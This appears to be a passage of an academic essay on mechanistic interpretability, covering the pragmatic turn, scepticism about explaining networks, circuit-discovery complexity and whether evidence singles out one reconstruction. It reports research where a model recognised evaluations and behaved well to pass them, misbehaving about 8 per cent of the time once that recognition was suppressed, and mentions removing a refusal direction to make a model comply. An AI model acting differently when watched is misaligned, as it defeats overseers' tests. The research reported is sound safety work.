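Many practitioners reached a similar position through disappointment with their own methods. In late November 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which researchers can attempt on current models and which stand in for problems they expect with future ones. In one, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to discover it. The team recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its chain of thought, and inventing new ones only if those fail.

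The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. Researchers had measured progress by how accurately they could rebuild the activations from the features, but they could not say how a given error would affect anything they wanted to do. The team had also expected a classifier built on interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar inputs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in kinds of prompt absent from the classifier's training data, and ordinary linear probes did better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that simpler methods matched the autoencoders on several tasks.

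Full reverse engineering also faces more general obstacles. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret. Models also now work through long chains of thought and use outside tools, so researchers have far more to reverse-engineer than a single pass through the network. Google DeepMind still describes full reverse engineering as one bet among several, and wants researchers to judge it by what it achieves on tasks.

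A critic commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that this way of choosing projects discourages important discoveries, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance what his theory would be good for. The team answers that research with regular feedback makes faster progress, and that it wants results within about ten years. Even if the critic is right, the objection is a reason to fund some research with no immediate use, not evidence that an account that lets people predict and control a network is inadequate.

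By 2026 the approach had become established in the field but not dominant. Barez and colleagues list it as one of six research orientations and say that none is best for every purpose. Work on sparse autoencoders has continued, though some of it supports the team's doubts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in an artificial test, three of four designs recovered less than a tenth of the true features even though they rebuilt the activations fairly well.

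### Inputs that nobody has tested

The main objection is that a predictor may work on every input anyone has tried and fail on the next. Suppose the lender moves his form to an app that turns everything into capitals. Each of his 100 applicants now scores at least 3.0, and the network refuses them all. Someone who relied on the letter still expects it to refuse only the 45 with high debts, so she is right about 45 applicants instead of 85. Anyone who knew about the weight of 3 could have warned the lender before he launched the app.

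A tester without access to the weights could also have found the problem by submitting a form in capitals from someone with no debts. But she would have had to think of trying that, and knowing the mechanism is supposed to let her work out which of the countless possible inputs to try.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument against the pragmatic approach in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Suppose researchers find activations that correlate with a model's refusals of harmful requests, and can make it refuse by changing them. This shows that the change works under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the only mechanism of refusal or that the change will work against a new trick for getting round refusals. But the same paper cites a circuit that explained a behaviour on the test inputs and proved brittle on different ones,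 so claims about mechanisms can also fail on new inputs. Someone who trusts a wrong claim about a mechanism may then look for failures in the wrong place.

So it matters whether anyone has ever used knowledge of a mechanism to predict a failure that behavioural testing missed. The closest case in the pragmatic literature concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's usual tests found misaligned behaviour in 0 per cent of cases, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted this direction and reran the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8 per cent.

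Access to the model's internals was clearly valuable here, but the researchers altered the model and observed what it did, rather than working out from a mechanism when it would misbehave. Google DeepMind stresses that the researchers' understanding of the model was highly incomplete. The alteration may also have had effects other than stopping the model from recognising tests, so 8 per cent may not be the rate at which the unaltered model would misbehave when it thinks nobody is testing it.

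CLIP, the network that misclassified an apple because of the label stuck on it, is a better example of prediction. Understanding only some of its neurons let researchers predict mistakes of a kind that ordinary tests had missed. But testers might have found the same mistakes without studying the neurons, by sticking handwritten labels on objects.

Some failures would also go unnoticed in any test of an unaltered model. If a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make it comply. Google DeepMind cites this as a prediction that researchers can check. The prediction matters to a company that publishes its model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove the direction. But the objection was about new inputs, not tampering. A fairer test would give one team access to a network's internals and another access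 only to its outputs. With the same time and money, each team would list the inputs on which it expects the network to fail before anyone tries them.

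## The sceptical view: some networks may have no reasoning that people can follow

A team with access to a network's internals has an advantage only if it can make sense of what it finds there. Sceptics doubt that it always can. They may mean that no adequate account of a network's reasoning exists, that one exists but no human could grasp it, or that getting one would take a great deal of money and computing. More money and faster computers would help in the third case but not in the first.

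### Computation without human concepts

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, distinguished three reasons why people can't see how a learning algorithm works. Its owners may keep it secret, and most people can't read code. Even for an expert with full access, the mathematics may not fit "the demands of human-scale reasoning", because it handles a huge number of quantities at once. Publishing the weights and teaching more people to program would address the first two problems but not the third.

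Fazi (2021), in *Beyond Human*, argues that human and machine abstraction are incommensurable, a term from Greek mathematics for lengths that have no common unit, such as the side and diagonal of a square. A person may recognise a handwritten zero as an upright oval, while a network trained on thousands of scans responds to complex patterns of darker and lighter pixels, which it receives as tables of numbers. Fazi holds that no person would or could have picked out these patterns. She argues that sharing an abstraction requires some common experience, and that people and computers have none.

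However, a computation can be foreign to human habits and still be easy to follow. No banker would have thought of judging applicants the way the caps-lock network does, yet anyone can do the sum it computes. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 also started from pixels, and researchers could still describe how the network built curves out of edges. Fazi must also show that people could not describe a network's patterns in terms they already have or could learn, which may be true of only some networks.

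Donald Davidson, who held that reasons are causes, also objected to incommensurability in general. He argued in 1974 that we can't recognise something as a language unless we already understand part of it. Shane Denson applies this to language models. When we call a model's false statement an error, he says, we assume that its words are about the world we share. Fazi, in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, replies that the error exists only for the people who read it. In her view, the model continued the text in a probable way, and people and machines can exchange words without exchanging meanings. But she also says that comparing human and machine abstraction is difficult rather than impossible. If her argument is sound, at most a partial translation is possible.

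Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, describe how a machine might have a concept that people lack. In their example, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. A system searches medical records, weather reports, traffic data and other sources, and picks out one crucial factor. It gives some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure as examples of this factor. Our language may have no word, or combination of words, for what these have in common. In a more extreme example, a system that draws maps keeps redesigning its own methods until the maps mix spatial, temporal and political relations and contain nothing like names or predicates. We at least know that the crucial factor is a category, but we might not know what sort of meaning to look for in the maps.

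Cappelen and Dever argue only that such alien content is possible, and they think people could find ways to deal with it. One way, which they call bridging, is to find a content of our own that plays a similar role. For example, "ouch" expresses pain rather than reporting it, but a listener who takes it to mean "I am in pain" will understand the speaker well enough. The other, integration, is to acquire the alien concept. We could coin the word "gloobish" for whatever makes the system's red light flash, but this would only label something we don't understand. To acquire the concept, we would need a word that means what the system's output means, and it is unclear what that would take.

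If neither way worked, the network's reasoning would exist, but people could not follow it. If only bridging worked, people would have an approximate reconstruction and might struggle to tell how accurate it was.

### The length of a true description

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, base their scepticism on size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can easily keep in mind is about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is roughly a billion times shorter. They think such a short explanation is unlikely to capture what the model does, because if it could, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would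 have been solved ages ago.

Some functions certainly have no short description. Suppose a lender's form has 20 yes-or-no questions. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways to fill it in, and a complete lending policy assigns "lend" or "refuse" to each, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible policies. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are fewer than 2^8,000 descriptions shorter than a kilobyte, and almost no policy has a description that short. If the lender tossed a coin for each possible form and trained a network to memorise the results, a complete account of the network's policy would be about as long as the list of results.

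But that network would be useless on any form missing from its training data. The networks people rely on do well on new inputs, so they must have learned some regularities, and the dispute is about how much these regularities shorten the description. The size of the file is a poor guide to this, since Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves point out that models often behave much the same after entire layers are removed, which suggests that much of the file is redundant.

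The sceptics' argument about exceptions is stronger. Much of a model's complexity may handle rare cases for which no simple rule works. A summary leaves out these cases, which are often where a system does harm. A pupil who uses the ideal gas law can look up the conditions in which it fails, but nobody has such a list for a summary of a large model.

Even so, an account of a single answer may be much shorter than an account of the whole model, just as directions from a station to a hotel are much shorter than a full set of maps of France. People also understand many subjects that they can't keep in mind all at once, such as medicine. If the incompressibility argument is sound, no account of everything a large model does can be both brief and complete, but people might still have brief accounts of particular answers, or a long account that they learn piece by piece.

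Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists start from weather systems rather than molecules. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reply that this is compatible with mechanistic explanation. Biologists find mechanisms in ecosystems, organs and cells, and none of these levels is uniquely mechanistic. An account of a large pattern can therefore be mechanistic, as long as it explains what the pattern does and how. This answers the charge that the field is reductionist, but it doesn't show that a higher-level account would cover the exceptions.

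### Many mechanisms at once

A reconstruction usually presents a single line of thought, such as "find the state, then find its capital". In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) review research on the internals of language models and conclude that the models use quite different mechanisms in parallel. Some mechanisms recall passages of the training text word for word, or rely on which words usually follow which. Others exploit shallow correlations. More sophisticated ones connect facts or apply a compact general rule, but they work alongside the cruder ones instead of replacing them.

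A model asked for the capital of Texas may have stored a connection between the state and the city. It may also tend to continue the phrase "the capital of Texas is" with the word that most often came next in its training text. If both mechanisms favour "Austin", "it used a stored fact" and "it repeated a common phrase" are each only part of the explanation.

A network that adds up 400 small contributions, none of them more than 1 per cent of the total, is harder to explain than one with two mechanisms, where one can describe both. A list of the ten largest contributions would cover at most a tenth of the total, and those ten might not form a train of thought. The output would be like an election result, which comes from an exact count but doesn't reflect any single voter's reasoning. People may sometimes be in a similar position. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention a driver who can't say why she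 chose one parking space over the next, because too many small influences played a part.

On the algorithmic view, adding 400 contributions is still an algorithm, so a reconstruction exists, though it is tedious and perhaps too long to be useful. On the reasons view, the network may not have given its answer in light of any consideration, and then there is nothing to reconstruct. Beckmann and Queloz, who don't draw this sceptical conclusion, recommend asking which mechanisms produce the network's output in a given task. There may be one mechanism for some tasks and hundreds for others.

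### Categories that researchers bring with them

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, object to dividing a model into parts that people can name. For contrast, they describe a clinic that uses a score to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. A patient gets one point for an abnormal heart trace, one for a raised level of troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle) and half a point for being over 65, and loses a point if the pain has a clear cause other than the heart. Patients with at least two points get the appointment. A 70-year-old with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points, and a raised troponin level would bring her to 2.5, which is enough. The staff can follow the score easily because it consists of categories they already use.

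A language model doesn't come with a list of the concepts it uses, so researchers have to supply one. To interpret attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features behind an answer, they group features by hand under headings such as "Texas". Pafla and colleagues worry about what the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith calls inscription errors, in which people impose their own assumptions on a system and then mistake them for discoveries about it.

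Interventions give some protection against this, since the swap that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento" would hardly have worked if "Texas" had been only the researchers' label. A label can still be too narrow or too broad. A feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, might stand for bridges or for famous landmarks. Beckmann and Queloz report that researchers checked this and found that the feature activated most strongly only when the input concerned that bridge, though it responded weakly to similar ones. Such checks can correct a bad label, but researchers can test only the labels that somebody has thought of.

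Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true set of parts. The same method finds more or fewer features, and finer or coarser ones, depending on the settings researchers choose. This variation is a serious problem only if there is a single correct way to divide the network. People divide a country into postal districts or river basins for their own purposes, but only the river basins help predict where a flood will go. Williams and colleagues would likewise judge a network's parts by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

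So human categories don't necessarily make a reconstruction false. If the abstraction argument is sound, the danger is that a reconstruction leaves out whatever doesn't fit those categories without anyone noticing. Pafla and colleagues accept that such accounts can be valuable for analysing and debugging models, but doubt that they help people who use a model in their everyday work.

### The difficulty of finding a circuit

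Even if a network contains a circuit that people could follow, somebody has to find it. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard this is. They defined a family of mathematical problems about simple layered networks. One problem is to find a circuit of at most a given size that produces the network's output by itself. Another is to find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output. Others involve fixing some neurons at chosen values or copying in their values from a different input. A problem may concern a single input or every possible input.

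They proved that many of these problems are intractable. Roughly, this means that no method can solve every case in a reasonable time as networks grow, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Testing every possible circuit would take too long even for a small network. A network of 100 neurons has 2^100 sets of neurons, or about 1.3 × 10^30, and a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. Many of the problems remain intractable even if the answer only has to be guaranteed to be close to the best one.

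Some more modest problems are tractable. One is to find neurons that are strongly active for every input on one list and for none on another. Another is to find a circuit with at least one essential neuron, even if others are superfluous. To find such a circuit, a researcher can put the neurons in any order and consider removing them one after another. The output is correct at the start. If it is wrong once all the neurons are gone, then at some point removing a single neuron must make it wrong. The researcher can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about ten tests for 1,000 neurons.

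The intractability results are about worst cases. A proof that the problem is hard needs only some networks in which finding the circuit amounts to solving a very difficult puzzle, and training may rarely produce such networks. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training a network of three neurons is hard in this sense, yet companies now routinely train networks with billions of weights. Finding circuits in trained networks may also prove manageable, but the success of training does not show that it will. Even a search method that works well in practice is not guaranteed to find the smallest circuit.

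These results therefore support the claim that reconstructions are hard to find. They can't show that a network has none, because the whole network always counts as a circuit that produces its own output. Whether people could follow a smaller circuit is a separate question. There is also some practical evidence of this difficulty. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a study of the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla in which identifying the neurons involved in one task took months, and those neurons did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

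### Explanatory optimism

The stronger forms of scepticism contradict the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that succeed on new inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability needs this principle because the field aims at understanding. If people could not understand accurate explanations, researchers could still catalogue mechanisms, but nobody would understand the networks. People would have to base their trust in a network on its past accuracy.

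The field's need for the principle is not evidence that the principle is true. Researchers need it only if they aim to understand whatever networks learn. They can study one network without assuming anything about all of them, since the account of the curve detectors would be correct even if nobody could ever understand a language model.

The main support for the principle is the link between generalising and compression. A record of a pendulum's position over an hour is a long list of numbers, but an equation and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that training data contain such regularities because the world does, and that a network generalises to the extent that it learns them. A network trained on random data may memorise its examples but can't generalise, which was the problem with the coin-tossing lender's network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede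 that a network may also rely on memorised answers or a collection of faulty rules of thumb, though researchers have found genuine algorithms in some networks. According to Beckmann and Queloz, when a network suddenly goes from memorising its examples to generalising, its internal complexity typically falls.

But something can be compressible and still be too long for people to understand. Suppose a network trained on 50 terabytes of text takes up one terabyte. Even if it captures all the regularities in the text, it is still too long for anyone to read. Optimists therefore also need a reason to think that people could understand something that long. The physicist David Deutsch, whose account of explanation influenced Ayonrinde and Jaburi, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can in principle understand anything that can be explained. Even if he is right, an explanation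 could take longer than a lifetime to learn, so his argument does not refute the sceptical view that reconstruction takes too much work.

There is some direct evidence that people can acquire a machine's concepts. AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in its activations. They kept those that another network could learn from examples and that seemed to go beyond what human games contain, then chose chess positions that illustrated each concept well.

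They then worked with four top grandmasters. The players first tried to find the best moves in some of these positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better after seeing AlphaZero's moves. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain knowledge that people lack but could learn.

Four players are too few to show how common such learning is, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual positions. Comparing them with grandmasters who practised on the same positions without seeing AlphaZero's moves would help to show how much. The researchers had also discarded concepts that another network couldn't learn, which made success more likely. Chess is a favourable case too, since grandmasters and AlphaZero share a board, a set of rules and a goal. The study is therefore evidence that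 people can acquire some of a machine's concepts, but not that they could acquire all of them.

The grandmasters learned from examples, much as Cappelen and Dever suggest people might pick up an alien category. A player who can now find AlphaZero's move may still be unable to say what the positions have in common, just as many people can recognise a face without being able to describe it. She would then have the concept, or something close to it, but could not yet explain to anyone else why AlphaZero chose the move.

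## Whether the evidence can single out one reconstruction

Even if people can follow an account of a network and it has passed every test researchers set, a different account might pass the same tests. A reconstruction is identifiable if the evidence and the agreed criteria rule out every other candidate. Philosophers of language argued about a similar problem decades ago, when they asked which rules a speaker follows.

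### Rules that fit and rules that guide

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), W. V. Quine distinguished fitting a rule from being guided by it. A speaker fits a rule if her behaviour conforms to it, and is guided by it only if she knows the rule and can state it. Linguists claim something in between, that a grammar guides people who have never heard of it. Quine objected that two grammars may allow exactly the same sentences. Every speaker then fits both, and it is unclear what would make it true that she follows one rather than the other.

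Gareth Evans replied in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981) with the example of a language that has ten names and ten predicates. Every sentence joins one name to one predicate, as in "Anna is tall", so there are 100 sentences. One theory of what a speaker knows has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. Another has an axiom for each of the 20 names and predicates, and one more for combining them. Each sentence has the same meaning under both theories, so both fit a fluent speaker.

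The theories differ about what happens when she forgets or learns something. If she knows the word axioms and forgets the one for "Anna", she stops understanding ten sentences at once, but if she knows 100 separate axioms and forgets one, she stops understanding only one sentence. If she learns an eleventh name from a single sentence, the word axioms let her understand nine more, while the 100 axioms let her understand no others. Evans held that she tacitly knows the axiom for "Anna" if a single state in her explains her understanding of all ten sentences.

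Researchers use the same logic when they ablate part of a network, by removing it or setting its activations to zero, and see which abilities disappear together. But the pattern of loss can mislead. A speaker might store ten separate sentences about Anna side by side in her brain, so that one small injury destroyed them all. Martin Davies's refinement, in *Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory* (1987), deals with this by requiring the causal structure in the speaker to mirror the derivations in the theory. Wherever the theory uses one axiom to derive the meanings of several sentences, one state must help to cause her understanding of each. Ten neighbouring states don't meet this requirement. We could distinguish them from a single shared state by altering a state instead of destroying it. If one change makes her take "Anna" to mean Berta in all ten sentences, she has a single state for the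 name.

Davies's condition can separate theories that differ by only one axiom. Suppose a theory has only the 20 word axioms, because each predicate's axiom also covers how to combine the predicate with a name. On the 21-axiom theory, an injury to one state could leave the speaker knowing every word but understanding no sentence. The 20-axiom theory rules this out, because no single state is responsible for combining words.

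Networks can differ in the way that Evans's speakers do. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 networks trained to track whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence of 0s and 1s is odd or even. All 30 were right every time. The researchers then looked in each network for the smallest set of units whose activations, when copied from a run on one input into a run on another, made the network give the first input's answer in more than 90 per cent of cases. The set contained two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

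An ablation may also show that an answer depends on certain neurons without showing what information they carry. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied 12 neurons in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, as it answered ten questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But copying in the 12 neurons' values from a question about a different country changed hardly anything, because their values were nearly the same for every question. There was therefore no sign that they carried information about a particular country. Similarly, a general anaesthetic would stop Evans's speaker from understanding sentences about Anna, but its effect would not be specific to those sentences.

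### Rocks and walls

Evans and Davies assume that we know what counts as a single state. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that if we may group a system's physical states as we please, every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of program that moves between a fixed number of states. Suppose a program alternates between A and B. Over four seconds, a rock passes through four physical states, all different because its surroundings keep changing. If we define A as "the first or third state" and B as "the second or fourth", the rock goes through A, B, A, B. John Searle argued similarly in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time. If Putnam and Searle are right, a network runs every algorithm, so the claim that it runs a particular one is trivially true.

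David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did. A system implements a program only if it would also have made the right transitions from other states. Chalmers showed that an object containing a clock and a dial could meet this condition for any finite-state program that takes no input, so he also required the program's states to have several parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the system, with matching causal relations between them. A rock almost certainly fails this requirement. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) adds that relabelling a wall's states afterwards doesn't give the wall outputs that respond to different inputs.

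Causal abstraction meets both of Chalmers's requirements. Interchange interventions test counterfactuals, and an alignment gives each variable its own part of the network. But unlike a wall, a network responds to its inputs and has many parts to choose from. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue that a recent theorem amounts to an even stronger triviality argument that also applies to causal definitions like Chalmers's.

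### Alignments without restrictions

The theorem concerns the translation that researchers apply to activations before they swap them. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows more complex translations.

The XOR network shows what a freer translation can do. The two-case algorithm, which checks separately for (1,0) and (0,1), failed there because the neurons had the same values for both. Suppose training had given the first input a weight of 1.01 in the first neuron, which adds the inputs. The neuron's value would be 1 for (0,1) and 1.01 for (1,0), and the network's answers would stay the same. A translation that can treat every value separately could use this difference to tell the two inputs apart. The translation also determines which activations the researchers put back into the network after a swap, so it could supply activations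 that produce whatever output the two-case algorithm predicts, including activations that never occur in a normal run. The algorithm would then pass on all sixteen pairs of inputs, which it could not do with a rotation or any other linear translation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that something similar holds in general. Any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network, under some reversible translation, if five conditions hold:

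1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts and digital images can.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
3. At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The original XOR network fails the second condition, so the two-case algorithm could not pass there. Sutter and colleagues think the conditions are reasonable for networks in use, though they acknowledge exceptions.

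They also tested how easily a computer can find such translations. One experiment reused the earlier task of comparing two equalities. With linear translations, the obvious algorithm matched the early layers of a trained network much better than the third layer. With non-linear translations it matched all three layers almost perfectly, so the results no longer suggested where the network stored the equalities. Non-linear translations even let the algorithm score over 80 per cent on networks with random weights.

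Another experiment used language models from the Pythia family. In a typical input, Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the other person. Sutter and colleagues could still align this algorithm with models of 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task, and the agreement was perfect with untrained models of every size.

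An untrained model doesn't run an algorithm for finding the recipient of a mango. The translation was a network that the researchers had trained, so it could supply the algorithm that the model lacked. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes a network that solves the task. But agreement was low when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the translation's training data. In the equality task, an algorithm that copies the first item scored only about 50 per cent with every kind of translation, apparently because even the non-linear one was not powerful enough. A translation that exists in theory may therefore be very hard to find.

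### Thousands of accounts of one small network

Restricting the translations does not by itself leave a single account. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) swapped the values of whole neurons without first applying a rotation or any other translation. They used a network small enough for a computer to search exhaustively, with two layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR.

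They first ran every possible sub-network by itself, and 85 gave the right answer every time. For each of these, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with their activations. There were 535.8 readings per sub-network on average, and 45,543 in all. They then started from the OR-first and two-case algorithms and looked for neurons that could stand for the intermediate values. This search found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

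Larger networks had more possible explanations. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer possible explanations, but the decline levelled off after four functions. In a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that could perform those layers' part of the task.

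The larger numbers make the problem look worse than it is. A sub-network that computes XOR by itself fits the behaviour, but it may not produce the answer when the whole network is running. Some accounts also differ only trivially. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that adding a variable that contributes nothing to the output gives a new account that is still faithful. The 159 alignments are harder to dismiss because they passed an intervention test on the intact network and include two different algorithms.

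In some networks, several accounts of the reasoning may all be true. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites an analysis of the language model Llama-2 7B in which several interchangeable pathways produced the answer at the same time. Someone who describes one of these pathways is wrong only if they say it is the only one.

Yavuz's results in three small language models were mixed. He asked the models questions that take two steps, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to the villain, Scar. He then replaced the values of 12 neurons with their values from a question about the first step alone. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer (in this example, "Simba") in 28 of 32 questions, while doing the same with 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with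 no neuron in common could each change the preference.

This need not mean that the model had two ways of reasoning. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so any subset with enough combined influence could determine the answer. Such alternatives were also more common when the model only weakly preferred the right answer, though Yavuz calls this finding exploratory. A fair description would list all 12 neurons as pushing towards "Simba" and give the strength of each.

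### More than one set of beliefs

The same problem arises for Chalmers's proposed thought log, a running list of a system's beliefs and goals. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine argued that conflicting manuals for translating a foreign language could each fit everything its speakers say and do. Donald Davidson extended this to beliefs in *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974). We use what someone believes to work out what she means, and vice versa, so we can often compensate for a change in our account of one by changing our account of the other.

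A difference in beliefs can be offset by a difference in desires in the same way. Suppose the AI travel agent from the earlier example books a train although a coach costs 15 euros less. In one log, the agent believes the coach has a 20 per cent chance of being late and would pay 100 euros to avoid lateness, so the expected cost of lateness is 20 euros. In another, it believes the chance is 10 per cent and would pay 200 euros, which also gives 20. Both logs predict that the agent will book the train, and that it would switch to the coach if the coach were more than 20 euros cheaper.

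We could distinguish these two logs by offering the agent a bus that is certain to be late. On the first log, the agent would take the bus if it saved more than 100 euros, and on the second, only if it saved more than 200. But in a third possible log, the agent puts the coach's chance of lateness at 10 per cent, would pay 100 euros to avoid being late by bus, and minds being late by coach twice as much. This log implies the same choices as the first in every case so far.

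An interpreter would reject the third log as perverse. Davidson allowed for this, since he held that we must interpret people as largely rational and correct in their beliefs. He thought some indeterminacy would remain but wasn't alarmed by it, comparing it to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. That comparison is reassuring only if the remaining logs differ as harmlessly as the two scales do. Someone who wants to know whether the agent is misinformed about coaches needs to know which log is right.

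*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a conference abstract from 2026, applies the argument to thought logging. If an agent's attitudes are simply whatever best rationalises its behaviour and internal organisation, there may be no unique sequence of beliefs and desires to recover. The log would then depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract concludes that we must either reject this view of attitudes or defend constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

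Chalmers can take the first course, because he expects information and use to determine what a state represents. Researchers could look for activations that track the coach's chance of being late, change them, and see how the bookings change. This might well distinguish the first log from the third. But reading "10 per cent" from a list of activations requires a translation, and a translation with few enough constraints could give "20 per cent" for the same activations.

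### Narrowing the choice

The simplest remedy is to restrict the translations, usually to linear ones. This rules out the two-case algorithm for the altered XOR network. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of linear translations also rose roughly as the model's own performance did, as one would expect if they were tracking something the model had learned. But researchers have found nonlinear representations. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, in which the direction of an activation pattern encodes a symbol and the pattern's size encodes the symbol's place in the sequence. A method that permits only linear translations can't discover that a network works in some other way.

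Geiger and colleagues prefer to judge translations by whether they work in new cases. They accept that even a contrived translation shows that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because it gives perfect control over the behaviour, but they deny that this always explains much. A child who can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces should also manage a pair of arrows, if she is following a general algorithm. Likewise, a translation that picks out what a model really uses should work for names it wasn't fitted to. The translation in the mango experiment did not work for such names.

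This test also counts against the two-case account of the altered XOR network. If the inputs are (0.99,0) instead of (1,0), the first neuron's value is 0.9999. A translation that relies on the difference between 1 and 1.01 will mistake this for (0,1), whereas the OR-first alignment still works. Checking new cases removes accounts that depend on accidents of the data, but it may leave more than one. Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the inputs during training, and many rival accounts survived.

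Another approach is to compare accounts by their explanatory virtues, the properties that make an account more likely to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, developed a list of these partly because two research teams had given inconsistent accounts of the same small network. It includes simplicity, unification (connecting observations that seemed separate) and success with new data. They also want accounts to be hard to vary, which they define with the score

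hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

An account E is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score. An edit that adds a special exception to fix one failure also adds complexity, so it raises the score only if the gain in accuracy outweighs the added complexity.

Preferring the simpler account helps if we count the translation as part of the account. The two-case account of the altered XOR network needs a list of which activations to insert for each swap, which makes it much longer than its rival. Simplicity helps less when the alignments are equally straightforward. The two-case formula contains one more NOT than the OR-first formula, which is a weak basis for deciding what a network does. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures of simplicity, which may rank accounts differently: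 the number of things an account mentions, its length, and the length of the shortest program that would generate it.

A reconstruction's simplicity is evidence for it only if training tends to produce simple solutions. Geiger and colleagues cite research suggesting that networks learn partly by compressing their data. But language models also keep crude mechanisms alongside general ones, so the simplest account of an answer may leave out some of the mechanisms that produced it.

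Researchers could instead stop requiring a single account. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. They suggest that several accounts of a network may be acceptable if each lets people predict or control it. Accepting several accounts is reasonable when they predict the same result for every experiment, or when one is a more detailed version of the other. If two accounts predict different results for an experiment that nobody has run, researchers should run it before accepting both.

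Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is a unique reconstruction. They say that a network has an ur-explanation, an ideal account of its behaviour on given inputs in terms of the structures it learned. They adapt an argument that philosophers use to defend the truth of scientific theories: it would be a miracle if a theory far from the truth kept making accurate new predictions. By the same reasoning, a network that succeeds on new inputs must have captured some of the world's structure, and a researcher's account that predicts the activations at every layer is probably close to the ur-explanation.

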